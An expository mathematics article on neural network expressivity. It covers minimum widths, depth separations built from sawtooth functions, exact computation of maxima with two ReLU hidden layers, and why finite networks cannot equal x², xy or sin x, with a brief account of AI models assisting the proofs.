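| Uniform, cube | ReLU | 1 | 2 | 3 | Park and colleagues |
| Uniform, cube | ReLU, leaky ReLU | 2 | 2 | 4 | Hwang |
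| Uniform, cube | ELU, SELU | d | 2d | 2d + 1 | Yang and colleagues |
| Uniform, cube | ReLU and step together | d | q | max(d + 1, q) | Park and colleagues |

For uniform error with several outputs, Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, express the minimum width for leaky ReLU as max(d, q) plus the number of extra dimensions needed to approximate continuous functions by smooth, invertible maps. *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width* (2024) lists the exact values for ReLU and leaky ReLU in this setting as an open question.

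### Counting the pieces of a sawtooth

The advantage of depth is easiest to see with one input. Let g be the tent function, which is 2x from 0 to ½ and 2(1 − x) from ½ to 1. Two ReLU neurons compute it on this interval:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The values of g are also between 0 and 1, so the output of one copy can be the input of the next. Let g_s be the function we get by chaining s copies. At x = 0.3, the values of g₁ to g₅ are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4.

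As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) traces a whole tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, g(x) falls back to 0 and g(g(x)) traces the tent again in reverse. Each further copy of g doubles the number of teeth in the same way. So g_s is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth and 2^s straight pieces, and a network can compute it with only 2s neurons in s hidden layers.

A single hidden layer of m ReLU neurons gives at most m + 1 straight pieces, because each neuron adds at most one corner. Suppose such a network approximates g_s with an error below ½. Its output must be above ½ at every peak of g_s and below ½ at every valley, so it crosses the height ½ at least 2^s times. A straight piece crosses that height at most once, so the network needs at least 2^s pieces and therefore at least 2^s − 1 neurons. With fewer neurons, it again does no better than the constant ½. For s = 20, the network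 needs at least 1,048,575 neurons instead of 40.

We can count pieces similarly in a network with L hidden layers of at most m neurons each. A weighted sum of m functions with P pieces each has at most mP pieces. The ReLU at most doubles that, because each straight piece crosses zero at most once. Each layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most 2m, so the network has at most (2m)^L pieces. Approximating g₂₀ with an error below ½ therefore requires a width of at least 512 with two hidden layers, and at least 16 with four.

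Matus Telgarsky introduced this argument in 2015, and a more general theorem followed in 2016. As Mukherjee and Talukdar state it, for any whole number k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k neurons can approximate with an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, while a network of up to 20 layers would need more than a million to get below that error. Because the bound is on average error, the shallow networks' errors can't be confined to a few peaks.

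With two inputs, the straight pieces become flat regions of the plane. A single hidden layer of 40 neurons can bend the function along at most 40 lines, which divide the plane into at most 821 regions. If the 40 neurons instead form two sawtooths side by side, g₁₀(x) and g₁₀(y), their sum has 2²⁰ regions, about a million. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Montúfar and colleagues (2014) with an early general result of this kind, in which the number of regions grows exponentially with depth under mild conditions on the width.

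### One hidden layer against two

Telgarsky's theorem compares networks of very different depths. Eldan and Shamir (2016), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that going from one hidden layer to two can exponentially reduce the width required. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they constructed a probability distribution of inputs and a function that a network with two hidden layers can represent with a width that grows only polynomially with d. Under that distribution, a network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with d. The result holds for the usual activations, including the ReLU, the sigmoid and the step.

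Their function depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin, which suits a network with two hidden layers. The first layer can approximate each x_i² separately, a weighted sum of these gives the squared distance, and the second layer can approximate a function of that one number. A network with a single hidden layer has to build the function from neurons that each vary in only one direction.

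This theorem concerns growth as d increases, so it shows no advantage for a function of one or two variables. The error is also an average over a distribution chosen for the proof, and the function oscillates rapidly with distance. A smooth function such as x₁² + … + x_d² does not need exponentially many neurons in one hidden layer, because d separate approximations of x², placed side by side, are enough.

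### Squaring and multiplying with sawtooths

*Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) used the sawtooth to approximate x². Let f_m be the function made of 2^m straight segments joining the points of the parabola at x = 0, 1/2^m, 2/2^m, …, 1. When m = 0 there is one segment, so f₀(x) = x.

On a segment from a to a + h, the straight line is above x² by (x − a)(a + h − x), which is largest in the middle, at h²/4. Adding the midpoint as a new meeting point lowers the line by h²/4 there and by nothing at the ends. The change is therefore a tooth of height h²/4. All teeth in one refinement have the same height, because h is the same on every segment. When f_(m−1) becomes f_m, the old segments have length h = 2^(−(m−1)), so the height is 4^(−m) and

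f_(m−1)(x) − f_m(x) = g_m(x)/4^m.

Adding up all the refinements gives

x² ≈ f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

The segments of f_m have length 2^(−m), so the maximum error is 2^(−2m)/4 = 2^(−2m−2). With five sawtooths it is 2^(−12), or about 0.00024. At x = 0.3, the successive approximations are

- f₀ = 0.3
- f₁ = 0.3 − 0.6/4 = 0.15
- f₂ = 0.15 − 0.8/16 = 0.1
- f₃ = 0.1 − 0.4/64 = 0.09375
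- f₄ = 0.09375 − 0.8/256 = 0.090625
- f₅ = 0.090625 − 0.4/1024 ≈ 0.090234.

The last value is 0.000234 above the true value, 0.09.

In a network where each layer feeds only the next, two neurons per layer compute the next sawtooth and a third carries the sum so far. The first layer needs no third neuron, because ReLU(x) already equals x. The network therefore has 3m − 1 neurons in m hidden layers, or 14 for m = 5. Each additional sawtooth takes three more neurons and divides the error by four.

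A single hidden layer that uses the same 32 segments takes 32 neurons. It can do slightly better by moving all the segments down, but not by much. The best straight line on an interval of length h misses x² by at least h²/8. A network with P pieces has at least one piece of length 1/P or more on the interval from 0 to 1, so its error is at least 1/(8P²). For an error of 2^(−12), one hidden layer therefore needs at least 22 neurons, compared with Yarotsky's 14. The gap widens quickly at higher accuracy:

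| Maximum error for x² | Hidden layers in the deep network | Neurons in the deep network | Neurons in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−12) ≈ 0.00024 | 5 | 14 | at least 22 |
| 2^(−20) ≈ 0.00000095 | 9 | 26 | at least 362 |
| 2^(−40) ≈ 9 × 10^(−13) | 19 | 56 | at least 370,727 |

Products follow from squares because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). Since f_m approximates squares only for inputs between 0 and 1, the inputs first need rescaling. For x and y between −1 and 1, Yarotsky's method gives

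xy ≈ 2·[f_m(|x + y|/2) − f_m(|x|/2) − f_m(|y|/2)].

Two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value. Each f_m is too high by at most 2^(−2m−2), so the error in the brackets is at most twice that, and the error of the product is at most 4^(−m). With m = 5, this bound is less than 0.001, and the network has 48 neurons in six hidden layers. For x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, it outputs about 0.41953 instead of 0.42. If either input is 0, the output is exactly 0, because two of the three terms cancel and f_m(0) = 0.

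Repeated multiplication gives polynomials, and local polynomials can approximate other smooth functions. Yarotsky constructed networks that approximate, to within an error of ε, any function on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in absolute value. These networks have a depth of order ln(1/ε) and use on the order of ε^(−d/n)·ln(1/ε) neurons.

### Hard functions and ordinary ones

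The sawtooths and Eldan and Shamir's function were built to be hard for shallow networks to approximate. Pu and colleagues note that such separation theorems prove only that such functions exist, so they don't show how often depth helps with the functions people want to approximate.

The number of straight pieces is also a poor guide to what a deep network can approximate. Ten hidden layers of two neurons can produce a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces using only 61 weights and biases. But the corners of a general zigzag with 1,024 pieces can have 1,025 independently chosen heights, and varying 61 numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of these zigzags. The sawtooth needs so few parameters because all its teeth are alike, and the construction for x² works so well because the parabola has the same curvature everywhere.

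Depth helps much less when one architecture must approximate a whole class of smooth functions. Yarotsky showed that a ReLU architecture that can approximate every function in the class above to within error ε needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/(2n)) weights, whatever its depth. With ten inputs (d = 10) and one derivative (n = 1), halving the error multiplies this lower bound by 32. The bound covers the worst case, so individual functions in the class, such as x₁x₂, can need far fewer weights.

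One of Yarotsky's lower bounds does cover ordinary functions such as x², xy and sin x. For every twice continuously differentiable function that is not affine, a ReLU network with L hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2L)) neurons to approximate it to within ε, because the network must follow a curve with straight pieces. The bound matters little in practice at moderate accuracy, since five neurons in one hidden layer are enough to approximate x² to within 0.01.

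The bound also depends on the ReLU. A sigmoid network with one hidden layer can approximate x² to any accuracy with only three neurons, using the difference quotients of Leshno and colleagues. The large advantage of depth for this target therefore comes from the ReLU being piecewise linear, not from a general weakness of shallow networks.

Reducing the width can also increase the number of neurons needed. For each large enough k, Pu and colleagues found a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 2k² that narrower networks can't approximate to arbitrary accuracy if their width is at most k^(3/2), their depth is at most k + 1 and their weights stay within a fixed bound. These narrower networks can have on the order of k^(5/2) neurons, more than the wide network has when k is large. The result shows that reducing the width can require at least a polynomial increase in size, whereas reducing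 the depth can require an exponential one. In 2017, Pu and colleagues left open whether reducing the width can ever require an exponential increase too. In their experiments, narrow networks only slightly larger than the lower bound approximated randomly chosen wide ones with average mean squared errors between about 0.0003 and 0.008.

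## Which functions can a ReLU network compute exactly, and with how many layers?

A ReLU network can approximate x² with more and more straight segments, but it can never equal it. With enough hidden layers, it can exactly compute any function made of finitely many flat pieces. One hidden layer is enough to approximate such a function, but not always to compute it exactly. In 2021, four researchers conjectured that the number of layers needed grows with the number of inputs, and for several years partial results supported the conjecture. A theorem of October 2026 disproved it by showing that two hidden layers are always enough.

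### Flat pieces and nothing else

ReLU networks can compute all continuous piecewise linear functions and no others. Such a function is continuous and is affine on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces of its domain. Examples are |x|, the tent function and max(x, y).

A ReLU network can compute only continuous piecewise linear functions. Its inputs are affine functions, which belong to this class. A weighted sum of continuous piecewise linear functions is also continuous and piecewise linear, because we can overlay their pieces. Applying the ReLU to such a function g cuts the pieces along the flat boundaries where g = 0, keeps g where it is positive and replaces it with 0 where it is negative. So the outputs of every layer stay in this class.

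For the converse, let f be a continuous piecewise linear function and let g₁, …, g_p be the affine functions that it follows on its pieces. Cut the space along every boundary g_i = g_j. Inside each of the resulting cells, the order of the g's from smallest to largest is fixed, and f follows only one of them. For each cell C, let m_C be the minimum of all the g_j that are at least as large as f on C. Then f is the maximum of the functions m_C, for the following reasons:

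1. On C itself, m_C equals f, because the function that f follows there is one of the g_j in the minimum.
2. Take a point y inside C and any other point x, and draw the chord that joins the values of f at y and x. If f leaves y along the chord or below it, the g_j that f follows there equals f at y and is at most f at x. If f leaves y above the chord, it has to come back down. The g_j that it follows as it first returns is above the chord at y and no higher than the chord at x.
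3. Either way, some g_j is at least f at y, and therefore on all of C, so it is part of the minimum m_C. The same g_j is at most f at x, so m_C(x) ≤ f(x).

A network that can compute maxima and minima can therefore compute f. Minima need no separate construction, since min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y).

### The largest of 3, 7 and 5

A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, because max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x). With more numbers, it can take the maximum of each pair, then pair up the results and repeat until one number remains. If a number is not compared until a later layer, two neurons per layer can carry it forward unchanged, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

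For the inputs x₁ = 3, x₂ = 7 and x₃ = 5, the first hidden layer has five neurons:

- ReLU(x₁) = 3 and ReLU(−x₁) = 0
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 4
- ReLU(x₃) = 5 and ReLU(−x₃) = 0

The larger of the first two inputs is m = 3 − 0 + 4 = 7, and the third input is 5 − 0 = 5. Both are weighted sums of the neurons in the first hidden layer, so the second hidden layer can use them. Its three neurons compute ReLU(m) = 7, ReLU(−m) = 0 and ReLU(x₃ − m) = ReLU(−2) = 0. The output is 7 − 0 + 0 = 7.

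Two hidden layers are also enough to compute the maximum of four numbers, and each further layer doubles how many numbers the network can handle. The maximum of n numbers therefore takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers.

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a finite sum of terms ±max(ℓ₀, …, ℓ_n), where each term is the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute all the terms in parallel and add them at the end. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee (2018) concluded that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough for every such function, which is ten layers for a thousand inputs. The number of terms can be very large. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) state in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* that the best known bound is on the order of p^(n+1) for a function with p different affine pieces.

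The function max(0, x₁, …, x_n) is continuous and piecewise linear, so any depth that is enough to compute all such functions is enough to compute this one. Finding the depth needed for the whole class therefore reduces to finding the depth needed for this maximum.

### Turning maxima into polytopes

Nearly all progress on this question came from geometry. A linear function such as 2x − y corresponds to the point (2, −1) formed by its coefficients. The maximum of several linear functions corresponds to the convex hull of their points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Such a shape is called a polytope. Adding two such functions corresponds to taking the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other.

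For example, max(0, x, y, x + y) corresponds to the unit square, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The square is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, and indeed the function equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). We can also cut the square along a diagonal into two triangles. Their functions add up to that of the square, except that we have counted the diagonal twice:

max(0, x, y, x + y) = max(0, x, y) + max(x, y, x + y) − max(x, y).

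At x = 2 and y = −1, both sides equal 2. The same inclusion–exclusion rule holds whenever we cut a polytope into smaller polytopes, though Bakaev and colleagues note that the general proof is quite deep.

The rule also explains Wang and Sun's theorem. Identities such as max(a − b, c − d) = max(a + d, b + c) − (b + d) turn a maximum of minima into a difference of two maxima. If the functions have no constant terms, each of these maxima corresponds to a polytope in n-dimensional space. We can cut each polytope into simplices, which generalize triangles and tetrahedra to higher dimensions. A simplex in n dimensions has at most n + 1 corners, so its function is the maximum of at most n + 1 linear functions.

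The maximum of n independent numbers corresponds to a simplex with n corners. Under this correspondence, a single hidden layer can make line segments and add them, and each further layer can take convex hulls of pairs of existing shapes and add the results. The network can also subtract shapes, because output weights can be negative.

### Three inputs need two layers

Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017 that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers. The function max(0, x, y) is enough to show this. Its graph bends along the line x = y where both inputs are positive but is flat around that line where both are negative, whereas any bend in the graph of a one-hidden-layer network must extend along an entire line.

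A network with one hidden layer can't do this. Each neuron bends along a whole straight line, and crossing that line changes the network's slope by the same amount everywhere along it. If several neurons share a line, their changes add up to a constant, so the network either bends along the entire line or, if the changes cancel, doesn't bend anywhere on it. In *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, Safran (2026) found that the original proof had overlooked such cancellations and gave a complete proof.

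Nobody had found a function that needs three hidden layers, but it seemed hard to compute a maximum with fewer layers than the pairwise tree uses. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that the maximum of n numbers requires ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. The first open case was five numbers, for which the tree uses three hidden layers.

Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture in 2023 for networks with integer weights. Their argument is about whether volumes are even or odd, and it is simplest for max(0, x, y) and one hidden layer. The polytope is the triangle T with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let us measure areas in units of this triangle, so T has area 1. A network with one hidden layer and integer weights would give an equation T + P = Q, where P and Q are Minkowski sums of segments with integer endpoints. For polygons with integer corners,

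area(A + B) = area(A) + area(B) + 2V(A, B),

where V(A, B) is an integer called the mixed volume. So the area of a sum is odd or even according to the sum of the areas. Segments have area 0, which makes the areas of P and Q even. But then T + P has odd area and can't equal Q. With k hidden layers, the same kind of argument works in dimension 2^k.

The argument fails for weights such as ½, because rescaling the shapes to integer corners multiplies their areas by even numbers. Averkov and colleagues repaired it for weights that are decimal fractions by checking whether volumes are divisible by 3, which rescaling by a power of ten doesn't affect. They found that computing the maximum of n numbers with such weights takes at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers. More generally, if the denominators of all weights are powers of N, and p is a prime that doesn't divide N, the lower bound is ⌈log_p n⌉.

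Valerdi proved the conjecture for input-convex networks, which can add shapes but not subtract them. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho showed that the depth must grow at least like log log n if each neuron's output can bend only where two inputs are equal.

### Five inputs, then twelve

Bakaev and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2025 with a formula that fits in a few lines. Split the first four inputs into the pairs x₁, x₂ and x₃, x₄, and define

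- P_i = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x_i, x₃) + max(x_i, x₄)) for i = 1, 2
- P_i = max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max(x_i, x₁) + max(x_i, x₂)) for i = 3, 4
- Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)
- R_ij = max(2x₅, x_i + x_j, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄) for i = 1, 2 and j = 3, 4.

Then

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Two hidden layers are enough to compute each of the nine terms. For P₁, the first layer computes max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) and max(x₁, x₄), and the second takes the larger of the first maximum and the sum of the other two.

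For the inputs 7, 3, 5, 1 and 4, the P's are 14, 10, 12 and 10, Q is 10, and the R's are 12, 10, 10 and 10, so the formula gives ½(56 − 42) = 7. Because P₂ = R₂₃, P₃ = R₁₃, P₄ = R₁₄ and Q = R₂₄, these terms cancel in pairs and leave ½P₁ = x₁. The same cancellation occurs whenever x₁ is the largest input, and by symmetry a similar one occurs for x₂, x₃ and x₄. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, so the formula gives ½(5 · 2x₅ − 4 · 2x₅) = x₅.

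Bakaev and colleagues found the formula by cutting a tetrahedron into four pyramids with rhombic bases and joining each pyramid to a fifth corner. They used the idea repeatedly to reduce the depth for n inputs to ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1.

In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026), Rueß, Hertrich and colleagues used a computer to extend the two-layer result, first to ten inputs and then to twelve. Their networks compute pairwise maxima in the first layer and compare two sums of these in the second. They averaged each candidate over all orderings of the inputs, so they only had to check inputs in increasing order. For such inputs, max(x_i, x_j) is the one with the larger index, and each candidate becomes a linear function plus some ReLU terms. The search then amounts to solving linear equations that make the ReLU terms cancel and the linear part equal the last input.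 For twelve inputs, they had about 12.3 million candidates up to symmetry, and their solution uses 16,536 of them. They didn't have the computing resources for thirteen inputs.

The table shows how many numbers each method can compare with a given number of hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Pairwise tree | Construction of 2025 | Computer search of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
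| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different solutions for five to eight inputs. For six inputs, Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, arranged the inputs around a hexagon and obtained an identity that a person can verify by hand. The network has hidden layers of 17 and 41 neurons, and all its weights are multiples of 1/6.

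### Two layers for any number of inputs

*Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs. It follows from Wang and Sun's theorem that two hidden layers can compute every continuous piecewise linear function. One hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x, y), so two is the minimum that suffices for all such functions of two or more inputs.

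The proof builds the simplex from pyramids. Sums of segments include parallelograms, boxes and their higher-dimensional versions, called parallelepipeds. The convex hull of a parallelepiped and a single point is a pyramid, and its function has the form

max(c·x, Σ max(a_i·x, b_i·x)),

which takes two hidden layers. The task is to obtain the simplex by adding and subtracting pyramids.

Induction on the number of inputs makes this much easier. A polytope of lower dimension than the simplex corresponds to maxima of fewer numbers, which two layers can compute by the earlier steps of the induction. So the pyramid construction only has to be correct up to lower-dimensional pieces.

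Four inputs show how this works, although the pairwise tree already handles them. Start with the triangle for x₁, x₂ and x₃, and slide it along the segment from x₁ to x₄. It sweeps out a prism, which is the Minkowski sum of the triangle and a segment. A flat cut through x₂, x₃ and x₄ divides the prism into the tetrahedron we want and a pyramid with apex x₄. Inclusion–exclusion gives

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + ReLU(x₄ − x₁) + max(x₂, x₃, x₄) − max(x₄, max(x₂, x₃) + ReLU(x₄ − x₁)).

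The last term is the pyramid, and the other terms on the right side are lower-dimensional. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 9, the right side is 3 + 8 + 9 − 11 = 9.

Brunck and colleagues give two proofs of the general case. The more explicit one goes as follows for n inputs:

1. Enlarge the simplex n times and shift it so that it consists of all points y whose coordinates add up to 0 and are at least −1.
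2. Cut it according to which coordinates are positive. Each piece with n − 1 positive coordinates is a shifted copy of the original simplex, and there are n of these. Every other piece is a Minkowski sum of lower-dimensional simplices, so we can ignore it. For n = 3, a triangle of nine times the original area splits into three copies of the original and three parallelograms.
3. Cover the enlarged simplex with n!·2^(n−2) overlapping pyramids, half of them counted as +1 and half as −1. At almost every point with s positive coordinates, these counts add up to s!·(n − 1 − s)!, with a plus sign if s is odd and a minus sign if s is even. The total is therefore the same throughout each piece.
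4. The n copies of the original simplex each have the total ±(n − 1)!. Together they give ±n! times the simplex, up to lower-dimensional pieces. Dividing by ±n! gives the simplex itself.

The total in step 3 comes from a counting argument. For example, when n = 4, only pyramids associated with the smallest coordinate, −0.8, contribute to the total at the point (0.5, 0.6, −0.3, −0.8). These pyramids form one group for each ordering of the other three coordinates. Each ordering defines a walk that starts at 0, takes the three coordinates as steps and ends at 0.8. The contributions within a group cancel unless the walk steps up whenever it is below 0.8 and down whenever it is above 0.8. Only the orderings 0.5, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.6, 0.5, −0.3 satisfy this condition. Each of their groups contributes −1, so the total is −2, which matches −2!·1!.

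The other proof uses homological algebra, which studies when a closed surface is the boundary of something. Up to lower-dimensional pieces, a polytope is determined by its faces of one dimension less. By induction, each of these faces of the simplex has a representation by pyramids. The bases of these pyramids form a closed surface made of parallelepipeds. If parallelepipeds of one dimension higher can fill this surface, they are the bases of the pyramids we need. Some closed surfaces have no such filling, but Brunck and colleagues overcome this by combining the surface with a copy twice its size, cut into pieces of the original size.

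### The part AI models played

AI models contributed substantially to both proofs. According to Brunck and colleagues, the human authors devised the overall strategy of the homological proof, while OpenAI's models contributed the doubling trick and the proof of which surfaces have a filling. For the explicit proof, the authors proposed combining the pyramids of the five-input formula with ideas from the twelve-input search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then worked out small cases with the authors, found patterns in the solutions and proposed the concrete constructions behind the counting argument.

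Claude also translated the explicit proof into the proof-checking language Lean with minimal human intervention, and the authors checked that the formal definitions and statements matched the intended ones. The formal proof covers the maximum function. The step from maxima to all continuous piecewise linear functions uses Wang and Sun's theorem.

In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Brunck and colleagues mention two concurrent proofs, one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar and one by Zimmermann (2026). Zimmermann had seen a draft overview of their argument and used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to search for a simpler construction in Lean.

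### What two layers cost

Zimmermann's network for N inputs has N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 neurons in its first hidden layer, which grows like N². The width of the second is 2^(O(N log N)), meaning that its logarithm grows at most like N log N. This is an improvement on the recursive construction of Brunck and colleagues, for which Zimmermann gives a second-layer width of 2^(Θ(N²)). But the numbers from Zimmermann's exact formula are still enormous:

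| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Pairwise tree: hidden layers | Pairwise tree: all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 314 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 22 | 315,872 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 56 | about 1.25 × 10¹² | 4 | 31 |

For ten inputs, adding two layers reduces the number of neurons from more than a trillion to 31, so the theorem is no reason to build shallow networks in practice. Zimmermann notes that even extracting the weights is computationally intractable for large N.

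These widths are upper bounds, and much smaller networks may exist. For six inputs, Myrisiotis's construction uses 41 neurons in the second layer instead of 315,872. The best lower bounds are far below the widths of the known constructions. Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of at least about n²/8 to compute the maximum of n numbers, whatever its weights. For a thousand inputs, the bound is 124,749 neurons.

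Safran's proof reduces the problem to three inputs. It first converts the network, at most doubling its width, into one without biases in which every first-layer neuron depends on at least two inputs. The proof then assigns each first-layer neuron one pair of inputs on which it depends. By a classical theorem about graphs, if fewer than about n²/4 pairs are assigned, some three inputs have no assigned pair among them. Every first-layer neuron then depends on at least one input outside this triple. Setting the outside inputs to suitable, extremely negative values keeps each of these neurons permanently on or off. This makes the first layer linear, so the one remaining hidden layer would have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

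Repeating the argument gives a bound for deeper networks. With L hidden layers, the width must be at least 0.1·n^(1 + 1/(2^(L−1) − 1)), as long as L + 1 is at most log₂ log₂ n. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four.

A lower bound by Lu (2026) shows that the quadratic growth of Zimmermann's first layer is necessary. Zimmermann knows of no lower bound for the second layer that grows with the number of inputs, so it remains open whether computing maxima exactly in two layers requires exponentially many neurons.

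### Why the earlier lower bounds still hold

The theorem of October 2026 seems to contradict the logarithmic lower bounds, but those bounds concern networks with restricted weights. Brunck and colleagues divide by n!, which neither integers nor decimal fractions allow in general. The number of hidden layers necessary for the maximum of n numbers, for n ≥ 4, depends on the weights as follows:

| Allowed weights | Hidden layers |
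|---|---|
| Integers | exactly ⌈log₂ n⌉ |
| Binary or decimal fractions | at least ⌈log₃ n⌉, at most ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 |
| All rational or all real numbers | exactly 2 |

The difference between decimal fractions and other rational weights first matters at ten inputs. Two layers with decimal fractions as weights can compare at most nine numbers, because ten numbers require at least ⌈log₃ 10⌉ = 3 layers. The solutions of Rueß and colleagues use general fractions and need only two layers for ten to twelve inputs.

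The older bounds also show how complicated the weights must be. Averkov and colleagues proved that a network needs more than two hidden layers if there is a prime p, with p² less than n, that divides none of its weights' denominators. In a network with two hidden layers, every prime below √n must therefore divide at least one denominator. For a thousand inputs, these are the primes up to 31, whose product is about 2 × 10¹¹. Brunck and colleagues show that, in general, the weights need roughly √n bits of precision and that a number of bits polynomial in n is enough.

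This affects ordinary computers, because floating-point weights are binary fractions and can't equal 1/3. Even with perfect arithmetic, a network with such weights needs seven or eight hidden layers to compute the maximum of a thousand numbers exactly.

Approximating a function can take fewer layers than computing it exactly. Averkov and colleagues cite a result of Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) that networks with two hidden layers, integer weights and width n(n + 1) can approximate max(0, x₁, …, x_n) with arbitrarily small mean squared error when the inputs follow a continuous distribution. Computing this function exactly with integer weights requires a number of layers that grows with n.

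## Can a finite network equal x², xy or sin x?

No finite network built from the ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh or other common smooth activations like them equals x², xy or sin x, even on a very short interval. Two neurons with a smooth activation, plus a constant, can still approximate x² to any accuracy. A few other activations and layer types let a finite network represent one or more of these functions exactly. These results assume real numbers with unlimited precision.

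### Straight pieces and curves

A ReLU network with one input has finitely many straight pieces. In any interval we can therefore find a point a and a small distance h > 0 such that the network f is straight from a − h to a + h. There,

f(a + h) + f(a − h) − 2f(a) = 0.

For x² the same expression is (a + h)² + (a − h)² − 2a² = 2h², which is not zero. For sin x it is −2 sin a·(1 − cos h), which is also nonzero when sin a ≠ 0. If sin a = 0, shifting a slightly makes it nonzero. So the network differs from both functions somewhere in every interval.

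The same argument applies to xy. Along a line y = x + c, the product is x² + cx, so the expression above is again 2h². Every region of the plane contains a segment of such a line, so no ReLU network equals xy on any region. Extra layers can shrink the error quickly, but they only add more straight pieces.

### Smooth networks of any depth

The argument for smooth activations covers the sigmoid, tanh, the SiLU and two more functions:

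- softplus(t) = ln(1 + e^t), a smooth curve that approaches 0 on the left and the line t on the right.
- GELU(t) = t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

All five are analytic, and none is ever larger in absolute value than |t| + 1. Together, these two properties rule out x²:

1. Suppose every neuron in one layer is at most A + B|x| in absolute value, for some constants A and B. A weighted sum of these neurons then has a bound of the same form, and the activation adds at most 1. So the output of the whole network, whatever its depth, is at most A + B|x| for some A and B. Since x² eventually exceeds any such bound, no network equals x² on the whole line.
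2. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the difference D(x) = f(x) − x² between a network f and the target is analytic.
3. Suppose D is zero on some interval. Extend the interval to the right for as long as D stays zero, and suppose that this stops at a point c. All derivatives of D are zero just to the left of c, so by continuity they are zero at c as well. The power series of D at c then has only zero coefficients, so D is also zero a little beyond c. This contradicts the choice of c. The same argument works to the left, so D is zero on the whole line, which step 1 excludes.

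Since xy equals x² + cx along the line y = x + c, the same steps rule out xy on any region of the plane. In *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022) gave a similar proof for x² and networks with one hidden layer of softplus neurons. They used the function's slope instead of its size, since the slope of such a network is bounded and the slope of x² is not.

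Sigmoid and tanh networks can't even equal the function x, because their outputs are bounded. Networks with the other three activations can, because each activation satisfies σ(x) − σ(−x) = x.

### Hardy's theorem and the sine

The growth argument doesn't exclude sin x, which stays between −1 and 1, but sin x oscillates for ever. *Properties of Logarithmico-Exponential Functions* (Hardy, 1910) studies functions built in finitely many steps from x and real constants using arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms, with real values at every step. It proves that beyond some value of x, each such function is continuous, never changes sign and either never rises or never falls. Hardy described the class as "excluding altogether oscillating functions such as sin x".

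A sigmoid network with one hidden layer illustrates the idea of the proof. Each neuron is a fraction with denominator 1 + e^(−wx − b). Multiplying the network by all m denominators doesn't change its zeros, and it gives a sum of at most 2^m terms of the form c·e^(ax). In any sum of n such terms with different exponents, dividing by one term turns that term into a constant, and differentiating then removes it. Between any two zeros of a function, its derivative also has a zero (Rolle's theorem), so each round loses at most one zero. After n − 1 rounds, a single exponential is left, and it has no zeros. The sum therefore has at most n − 1 zeros, and a network with m sigmoid neurons has at most 2^m − 1 unless it is zero everywhere. Such a network can't equal sin x, which has a zero at every multiple of π. In the general proof, Hardy repeated this step with coefficients that are themselves simpler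 functions of the same class.

The theorem applies to networks of any depth whose activation has a real formula of this kind, including the sigmoid, tanh, softplus, SiLU and ReLU. The ReLU has one because max(0, t) = (t + √(t²))/2. The other four are analytic, so step 3 above extends the result for them from the whole line to every interval.

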